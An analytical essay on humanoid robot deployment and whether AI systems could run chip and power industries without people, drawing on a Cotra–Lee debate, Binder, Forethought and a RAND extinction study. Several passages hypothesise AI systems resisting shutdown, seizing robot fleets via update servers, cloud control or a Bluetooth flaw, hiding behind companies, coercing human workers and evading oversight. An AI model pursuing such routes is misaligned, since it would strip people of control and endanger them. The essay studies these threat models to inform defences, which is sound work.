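Counterpoint's breakdown is more informative because it separates factories from shows. By its count, companies shipped about 4,000 humanoids for factory and warehouse work in six months. But according to its December update, most of the recent growth had come from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while manufacturing and logistics were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Counterpoint expects clearer growth in those two sectors in early 2027. It had predicted in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 per cent of the robots installed in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics together took 18 per cent.

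In data production, a company buys robots to record them performing tasks, so that it or someone else can train better robot models. Tesla plans to do this on a large scale, with 10,000 to 20,000 of its own robots practising in what it calls the Optimus Academy. This demand is weak evidence of whether the robots are useful now, because the industry is partly its own customer. The data could help make later robots useful, though, if lack of data is what holds them back.

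Most organisations have not bought any humanoid robots. Laurente-Ticong reports in *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035* that the consulting firm Capgemini surveyed organisations in 16 countries in 2026 and found only 3 per cent expanding their use of humanoids across several operations or sites. Another 9 per cent reported limited use. Companies are slow to buy any new kind of equipment, so low adoption doesn't prove that the machines are bad. But it fits the view of Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who told Chan that most humanoids are performative, expensive to make and fragile.

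However, AgiBot took about four months to get its first workstation running at an electronics factory and only one to two weeks for each later one. If the same improvement happens at other factories, the number of working robots could grow quickly once a company has worked out how to get robots to do a particular job. A new job in a different factory might still take four months to set up.

### Speed, batteries and repairs

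Humanoids can already move fast. In 2026, one ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. But it had its own lane, a track mapped in advance and a support crew following in case something broke.

Humanoid robots are much slower than people at manual work. In January 2026, a UBTECH executive told the Financial Times that the company's Walker S2 was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only on certain tasks such as stacking boxes. During a trial at BMW's factory in South Carolina, a robot made by the American company Figure placed more than 90,000 metal parts. Figure reports that the robot ran for about 1,250 hours, which is about one part every 50 seconds. Those hours were spread over eleven months, whereas a full-time employee would have worked them in about seven. The robot's forearm failed more often than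 any other part.

Slow robots can make up for some of this by working longer. A robot that worked at half a person's speed for 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in ten hours. Agility Robotics, an American company, has set a target of more than 20 hours a day for its next Digit robot. Unitree lists a battery life of about two hours for the G1, its best-selling humanoid. UBTECH says the Walker S2 can change its own battery and work around the clock, according to Antena 3's *Roboți care construiesc roboți*. If that works reliably, battery life no longer seriously limits robots inside a factory. It would still limit them elsewhere, because a robot has to get back to a rack of charged batteries before its own runs out.

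Breakdowns are a harder problem. A robot that works 95 per cent of the time may be too unreliable for a production line where one stoppage holds up everything else. If a line used ten such robots and each broke down independently, all ten would be working at once only about 60 per cent of the time. A person can step in when a robot fails, but then the factory still needs that person. In UBTECH's laboratory, a system for unloading goods succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, so someone would have to deal with one attempt in four on average. Kiến Thức notes that UBTECH has not fully published how long its robots run without stopping, how often people intervene, or what upkeep costs. Those figures would be a much better measure of the robots' usefulness than the number shipped.

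### The person behind the robot

Some robots that appear to work by themselves have a human operator out of sight. On a Tesla earnings call in mid-2026, Musk said the impressive demonstrations on the internet were "pre-programmed or remote controlled" and that no humanoid could do generalised tasks, according to a transcript on AllMind. He has an interest in disparaging his competitors, but people also helped control Tesla's own Optimus robots remotely when they served drinks at a party in October 2024.

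Other companies are open about using remote operators. In 2025, the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 home robot, and told buyers that a remote operator could take over for chores it had not learned. Chan reports that when a woman in Beijing tried a robot cleaning service, the robot sorted her shoes and changed rubbish bags, but a human cleaner came too.

Teleoperation supports the sceptics, because it means that robots are less independent than they look. It is also a reason to worry about what a language model could do, because a program could control a robot through the same connection that people use to operate it from another city. If an operator can do a household's chores this way, the robot's body is good enough for those chores and only a better controller is missing. Tests with real robots have shown that the best language models are still far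 too slow and clumsy to replace a skilled operator, at least for fiddly jobs.

### Who could command a fleet?

The manufacturer's software can handle balance, so a language model needs little more than permission to send messages to a robot in order to command it. To command thousands at once, it would need access to something they all share, most obviously the system that delivers their software updates.

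A fleet update works much like an update to a phone:

1. The manufacturer trains a new version of its robot model, often on data that the robots have sent back, and tests it.
2. It signs the new software with a secret digital key and puts it on a server.
3. Each robot contacts the server, downloads the software, checks the signature and installs it.

A skill or mistake that one robot has learned can reach ten thousand others overnight in this way. Someone who broke into the server could also send out malicious software, though robots that check signatures properly would reject it unless the intruder had the signing key. Tesla wants to use what its Academy robots learn to improve the software on all its other robots. Leju, another Chinese manufacturer, trains and upgrades its robots through Huawei's cloud service, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000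 jedinica* (2026), so at least two companies influence what those robots can do.

Cloud control is more direct. If a large model in a data centre controls the robots, whoever runs the data centre can redirect every connected robot within seconds. But the owner has an easy defence, because a robot that depends on the cloud for its decisions can do little once it is disconnected. Disconnection is less effective against robots with powerful chips on board. Xpeng's Iron has three of the company's own AI chips, so software already installed on it could presumably keep running without a connection.

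A few companies make most of the robots. AgiBot and Unitree had about three-quarters of world shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. By the third quarter, their share had dropped to 55 per cent as UBTECH's grew, but the top five companies still had 85 per cent. If all five could update their robots remotely, anyone with access to their systems could reach most new humanoids. An AI system might have this access, but a dishonest employee or a government could just as easily have it.

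An intruder would not gain access to every robot, because many of Unitree's are in universities, where researchers often replace the manufacturer's software with their own. A company that lost control of its robots could also use the same update system to shut them down, if it noticed in time and the intruder had not locked it out. Concentration therefore makes it easier both to attack the robots and to shut them down.

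An attacker might not need the manufacturer to take control of a robot. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1, that let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control. A hijacked robot could then infect others nearby. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that researchers have also used text alone to make robots that run on language models act dangerously.

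A model would ordinarily get command of a fleet from the fleet's owner. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese companies to build language models deeply into general-purpose robots in the second half of 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. Customers want this because telling a robot what to do in plain words is much easier than programming it. Command is therefore the closest of the three conditions to being met, and it will probably be routine well before humanoids are good at most physical jobs.

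### The case for not worrying yet

Sceptics can point out that a robot in a room with people is easy to stop, because someone can press its emergency button, take out its battery or shut the door. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, so an adult could push it over, and its battery lasts only a couple of hours. Barez argues that robots should also have a physical emergency brake and zones around people that their arms cannot enter. Neither should depend on the AI making the right decision, so both would work against a hostile model as well as a confused one.

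This argument is strong as long as robots work beside people, as nearly all of them do now. It is weaker for a warehouse that runs at night with nobody in it. It also doesn't cover a robot that does harm while appearing to do its job, such as one that delivers the wrong chemical to a machine.

Humanoids are also a tiny share of the world's robots. China produced 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*. At that rate, about a week of its production equals the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in half a year. Amazon said in 2025 that it had a million robots in its warehouses, nearly all of them wheeled machines or fixed arms. Such machines cost less for the work they do, and many factories that already have them see little reason to buy a humanoid.

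Cars and delivery vans are a much more pressing concern than humanoid robots if the worry is that a program could seize machines across the country and cause sudden harm. A car weighs well over a tonne, travels at motorway speed and often receives software updates wirelessly. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep on an American highway from a computer miles away, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

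But specialised machines still need people around them, and those people might report a suspicious project. If humanoids could do those people's jobs, an AI system could run a project with far fewer witnesses, although it would still need to get hold of the robots without their owners noticing. Taking a thousand unnoticed would be difficult today, because that is about as many as AgiBot expects to have working in one chain of theme parks by the end of 2026. It would be much easier if a million were working in ordinary warehouses.

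Growing production therefore weakens the embodiment objection, but more slowly than the shipment figures suggest, because most of the robots shipped cannot yet do the work of the people they would have to replace. A factory that ran even fifty humanoids for a year without human intervention would be much stronger evidence against the objection than a sharp rise in shipments of dancing robots.

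## Could AI systems survive without people?

The claim that AI needs people to maintain its hardware also covers the people who supply electricity, spare parts and chips. A factory that ran for a year on fifty humanoid robots would still depend on those people elsewhere. If the claim is true, a hostile AI system that killed everyone would soon lose power and stop working.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra defined self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, as AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, which together could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Copying a model's weights onto existing computers doesn't meet the definition, because those computers eventually break.

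An AI system could be capable of doing all this and still not be self-sufficient if people kept some of the jobs. Cotra likes this feature of her definition. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to hand over the work within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do it, since automation would be faster and cheaper.

### What the machines would have to do

The AI systems and their robots would have to take over at least seven kinds of work:

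1. Power. Coal and gas plants need fuel deliveries and staff to deal with faults, so most would probably stop within days. Solar panels last for decades, but the lines and electronics that connect them need repairs.
2. Cooling. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If the pumps and fans that remove it stop, servers can overheat within minutes.
3. Repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults.
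4. Mining. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, much of which comes from one small town in North Carolina. A hurricane stopped mining there for a couple of weeks in 2024.
5. Wafers. Specialised plants purify silicon, grow it into large crystals and slice the crystals into thin discs.
6. Chip fabrication. A chip plant, or fab, builds circuits on each disc in hundreds of steps over several months. One company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). It relies on printing machines that only one Dutch company makes.
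7. Robot manufacture. Robots would do the physical work at all these sites, so the system would also need factories for robots and for the motors, batteries and sensors inside them.

Power, cooling and repairs would keep today's chips running for a while. But if a tenth of the chips failed each year and were not replaced, half would be gone in under seven years. Cotra's definition also requires growth. At first, the AIs could run more copies of themselves on the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more chips. Over centuries, they would have to find new raw materials and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

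Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, but no one has measured the number. One difficulty is deciding whom to count. The International Energy Agency counted about 67 million energy jobs worldwide in 2022, and data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. A proportional share of those jobs would be about a million. But 1.5 per cent of a grid's staff couldn't keep it running, because a power line needs a repair crew nearby however little of its current goes to data centres.

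Clara Collier, who chaired the 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee, found it hard to separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy. Holden Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes' *Weak Point in Most Important Century* that automating a small set of activities might be enough for explosive growth, and lists computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. But making these products depends on many other industries. A solar panel, for example, needs glass, aluminium and silver, each from an industry with its own machines and repair crews.

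### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages between full dependence on people and full independence from them. She defines each by comparing what an industry produces now with what it would produce if all the people, or all the AIs, were removed.

- Adequacy: AIs and machines can just barely keep an industry going without people.
- Parity: removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people would.
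- Supremacy: removing the people would speed it up.

A made-up industry that produces 100 chips a day shows the difference.

| Stage | People and AI together | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Parity | 100 | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 5 |

Farming today has not reached adequacy. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, but they would fall to zero without people, because combine harvesters don't drive themselves to the field or refuel themselves. Chess has reached supremacy, since a person working with a chess program can at best match the program playing alone, and only by accepting every move it suggests.

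Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which she defines to cover everything from mines to power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and would not be totally shocked to learn that it already has. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year of that. The resulting AIs would learn new skills from far less data than today's do, including the skills needed to control robots and run mines. After that, she writes, automating production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

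Her forecast is weakest at that last step. AI research takes place mostly on computers, where an agent can run an experiment and try again the same day. But a new chip factory takes years to build, and a mistake in its design may not show up until the factory is running.

Adequacy in production is also slightly easier to reach than self-sufficiency. An automated industry that made one new chip for every ten that failed would count as adequate because its output is above zero, but its AI population would shrink every year.

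### Ten years or fifty?

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Timothy B. Lee put the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra's forecast depends on AI getting much better at thinking before it gets good at physical work. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that by the early 2030s, AI systems will probably be better than any human expert at everything a person can do remotely. These systems could use human labour to build robots for themselves. Within a year or two, the robots might be running and repairing the chip factories and gathering the raw materials.

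Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired robots. He bases this forecast on how slowly working robots have spread. Around 2020, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company was much bigger but its robots were still uncommon. He can't say exactly why, but suspects a mixture of engineering work, repairs and thin profits.

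Delivering lunch is a fairly weak comparison, because students can walk to the canteen, while a company that could automate a chip plant would have much more to gain. But Brooks supports Lee's general point, writing that getting something to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

Cotra and Lee agree that growth in production becomes fairly predictable once factories are making a robot that works, but they disagree about whether that has happened. Cotra suspects that today's robot bodies are good enough, in which case better AI could make existing production lines useful very quickly. Lee thinks the hands are too crude. If so, today's shipments are little help in predicting when a useful robot will arrive.

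Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, agrees with Cotra. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he points out that people farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. These are good examples because a human was in control and the hands were much worse than human ones. They don't show that a hook could do every job in a chip plant, and Binder says remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not go.

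### A motor in the elbow

Robots' need for repairs may be a bigger problem than their hands. A person's cut finger heals, and a person can work for decades. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Six weeks is 1,008 hours, so this is right if the robot works as fast as the person and needs no repairs. A robot that lasted only a week would cost about $179 an hour, six times as much as the person, so no company would buy it.

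This matters to Cotra's forecast because she relies on companies installing the robots before anything goes wrong. Profit would matter less to an AI system that had already taken control. Suppose it had 10 million robots, each needed a new elbow motor every week, and another robot could fit one in two hours. The repairs would take 20 million hours a week, which is non-stop work for about 119,000 robots, or only 1.2 per cent of the fleet. But the system would also need 520 million motors a year and robots able to fit them, and robots have so far been bad at that kind of fine work.

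### Knowledge that isn't in the manual

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a particular problem. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which they learned through practice and have not written down.

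Cotra has two answers. Companies may train AI on the work of those people because automating it would be profitable, so the AI would already have the knowledge. Or the AIs may be intelligent enough to work it out from textbooks and trial and error, even if they do the job badly at first.

Lee doubted that replacing fab workers would be very profitable. He expects that routine tasks are already automated and that people mainly fix machines, so a fab without workers might not run much faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more fabs, since AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspects that the hard part of building fabs elsewhere is passing on tacit knowledge.

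TSMC's first plant in Arizona offers some evidence for both of them. In 2023 the company postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024, an executive said the share of usable chips in trial production was slightly higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. So the knowledge transferred within a few years, but with help from people who already had it.

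A better test of Lee's thought experiment is the effort to remake Fogbank, a secret material that the United States uses in some nuclear warheads. Production stopped around 1989. When engineers tried to make it again in the 2000s, with records and help from some of the former staff, it came out wrong. They eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that modern cleaning removed this impurity. The original workers had not known this, so an AI trained on everything they knew would have missed it too. But the engineers solved the problem by experiment, in years rather than decades.

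Fogbank is a single material, and a chip plant might have hundreds of such surprises. An AI system could investigate many of them at once, but this would help less with faults that hide one another than with independent problems, and each test batch can take months to pass through a fab. Cotra's better answer is that AI will already be running the plants. If it has worked there for five years and recorded every setting, very little would be lost when the people left.

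### The last 1 per cent

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or unloading a self-driving truck. This is often the cheapest arrangement, so the remaining work may never be worth automating. If an industry needs copper from a particular mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do whatever the machines cannot.

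Binder thinks the remaining tasks matter little. If people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because those freed from the other nineteen tasks can do the twentieth. This is a good answer to the claim that the last few tasks would stop economic growth, but it doesn't show that AI systems could survive without people. If everyone were dead, nobody would be left to do the remaining tasks, and a mine that was 99 per cent automatic might stop on the first day that something jammed.

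Some people might survive to do these tasks under direction. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which an AI population survives with the help of a thousand unskilled people. They would be directed through cameras and earpieces, much as Bricken imagined. Lee agreed that directed humans could sustain an AI population a decade or more before robots could do it alone, though he hoped people would refuse. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs are so varied and spread out. Cotra thought a few thousand might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots.

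Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects something similar at first, but with willing workers. In September 2025, he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a company with superintelligent AI could pay millions of people to build factories, while the AI watched through their phones and told them where each part goes. This assumes that good instructions can replace skill. The one randomised trial on laboratory work did not show this, though it tested models that are now old.

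The number of people an AI would need matters to Cotra because it determines how much cooperation the AI would need. If it needed 10 million people, it would have to control something like a country, whereas it could find or coerce a few hundred much more easily. In the debate, she said she would like a detailed map of the industry that tracks how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs. Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular, because he thinks specialised machines will always leave some work for a person. Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress.

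She also thinks AI systems might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots, if a superintelligence used people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades even with many smart AIs. Bacteria show that such machines are physically possible, but there is little other evidence either way.

### How soon could there be 10 million robots?

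If robots could replace people one for one, 10 million robots would be at the low end of Cotra's guess. The table extends Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030 at the same 70 per cent yearly growth, and compares it with production that doubles every year. It also shows how many robots would be working at the end of each year if each lasted two years, leaving only those made in the latest two years.

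| End of year | Doubling: total built | Doubling: still working | 70% growth: total built | 70% growth: still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 1.1 million | 0.8 million |
| 2032 | 7.6 million | 5.8 million | 3.4 million | 2.3 million |
| 2033 | 15.3 million | 11.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 million |
| 2034 | 30.7 million | 23.0 million | 10.04 million | 6.6 million |
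| 2035 | 61.4 million | 46.1 million | 17.1 million | 11.2 million |

If production doubles every year, the total number of robots passes 10 million in 2033. If it grows by 70 per cent a year, the total only just passes 10 million in 2034. Assuming that each robot lasts two years makes little difference, because most of the robots in a fast-growing fleet are new. The working fleet still reaches 10 million in 2033 with yearly doubling, and in 2035 at the slower rate.

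Robots' short lifespan matters much more once the fleet stops growing. A fleet of 10 million robots that last two years needs 5 million replacements a year to stay the same size. If people died and the robot factories stopped with them, the fleet would be gone within two years. A self-sufficient system would therefore need robots that could run the robot factories and all their suppliers, however many robots it started with.

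The dates do not depend much on Cotra's guess. If the system needed 100 million robots instead of 10 million, production that doubled each year would reach that number in 2036, only three years later than it would reach 10 million. Growth of 70 per cent a year would reach it in 2039. But production of few products grows that fast for so long. With yearly doubling, factories would have to make 61 million robots in 2036 alone, about two-thirds of the number of cars and other vehicles the world makes in a year.

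The bigger doubt is what the robots can do, since a forecast of shipments includes robots that greet shoppers and dance. Denain and Rivière point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that a robot able to do most manual work for a fraction of a person's cost would face nearly unlimited demand. Growth might then be faster than in the table. Without such a robot, buyers could run out at any time, and growth would stop.

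### An industrial explosion

Kokotajlo expects AI companies to buy car factories and convert them, as governments did in wartime, because robots and cars use similar parts. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought described where this might lead. AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then build more robot factories without people, and might double in number about once a year. Eventually, there could be tiny machines that double their number in days or weeks.

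Binder has tried to calculate the speed of the middle stage from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Suppose that a country's factories, mines and power stations are worth 100 units and produce 100 units of goods a year. People consume 80 units, 15 replace worn-out equipment, and the remaining 5 become additional equipment, so industry grows 5 per cent a year. The owners have little reason to build more factories, because there would be nobody to staff them. If robots did all the work and people consumed nothing, 85 units would become additional equipment, and industry would nearly double in a year.

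These numbers are invented, but the same logic applied to the real tables for 2017 gives a doubling time of about a year. The doubling time is still under two years when Binder allows for construction delays, and it is 20 months if people consume half of the output. Getting started would take longer, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time, then two years to double again.

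Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate. This also partly answers Lee's worry about repairs, since a robot that wears out ten times sooner costs about ten times as much to use. The need for minerals would not stop growth either, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Doing without fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to around two years.

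All this assumes that AI can already do human work at a competitive cost, which is much of what Lee doubts. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. According to one forum user who reposted it, Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

The tables also measure industries in dollars, so they can miss a scarce skill. They show how much chip-making equipment an industry uses, but not that only one company knows how to build the most important machine. An economy could have plenty of steel, power and robots and still lack that machine for years while people or AI systems learned to make it. This would stop an AI population from growing, because that requires advanced chips, but it would not stop robots from building houses or cars.

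Kokotajlo goes much further than Binder, arguing that a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, because grass does. But grass grows through cells that copy themselves, and no engineer knows how to build anything like them. Grass is evidence that such fast growth is physically possible, but it is a poor guide to how fast a robot economy could grow in the next twenty years.

### What dependence on people protects against

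An AI system with the goal of continuing to run would have a reason to keep its repair crews alive, because it would depend on them. That dependence would not give it a reason to obey them, just as slave owners depended on the people they enslaved without taking orders from them.

Workers can have power over those who depend on them. In May 1974, a strike that included power-station workers brought down Northern Ireland's government in two weeks. But those strikers knew whom they were striking against and had organised in advance. People who worked for an AI that hid behind ordinary companies might not know they were working for it. Turning off the electricity would also cut power to their own hospitals and water pumps.

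The system would not need everyone either. Thirty million people would be less than 0.4 per cent of the world's population. Those people would need farmers, doctors and teachers, which would raise the number considerably but probably still leave most people unnecessary to the machines. Binder worries about human rulers for a similar reason. Governments have had to take some notice of their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and a ruler with automated factories and weapons would not need them as either.

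Depending on people to keep running would not always restrain an AI system from harming them. A system that does not care about its own survival has no need to protect the people who maintain it. For example, an agent whose task ends on Friday doesn't need electricity on Saturday. A person who uses a model to attack others needs it to work only until the attack is over. A system that does want to survive might overestimate what its robots could do and find out too late that it still needed people.

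Human extinction is the outcome for which dependence ought to matter most. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, and two colleagues published a report in 2025 on whether AI could cause it. They began with the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that they examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. Nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, and even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, when a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team could not rule out extinction through a combination of diseases or through very powerful greenhouse gases. It concluded that an attempt would fail unless the AI could do four things:

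1. Set itself the goal of causing extinction.
2. Gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. Persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. Carry on without people to support it.

The fourth condition is there because some people would survive the first disaster, and the AI would have to keep acting against them after society had started to collapse. This condition is less demanding than Cotra's definition, because a system that only had to outlast isolated groups of survivors would not need to mine quartz or make chips. A data centre with its own solar panels, spare servers and enough working robots might last for years. Cotra argues that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. That is true of a system that aims to survive, but one without that aim could make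 the attempt much earlier.

In its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory argued that an AI could take control without killing everyone, then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It pointed out that the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of them. But the German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb another city, and an AI would need some equivalent. The group is right, though, that RAND's conditions apply only to extinction, and that control could come first. Cotra also thinks AI systems might take over the world while people still did key physical jobs for them.

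According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before people could lose control of it, but the article does not list maintaining its own power stations as one of these requirements.

One of Lee's readers at Understanding AI suggested banning robots that can do repairs that only humans can do now, partly to keep computers dependent on people. A ban could delay AI self-sufficiency if every major country kept to it, but Binder thinks the profits would always tempt some country to allow the robots. Even a successful ban wouldn't prevent harm from systems and users whose goals don't include their own survival.
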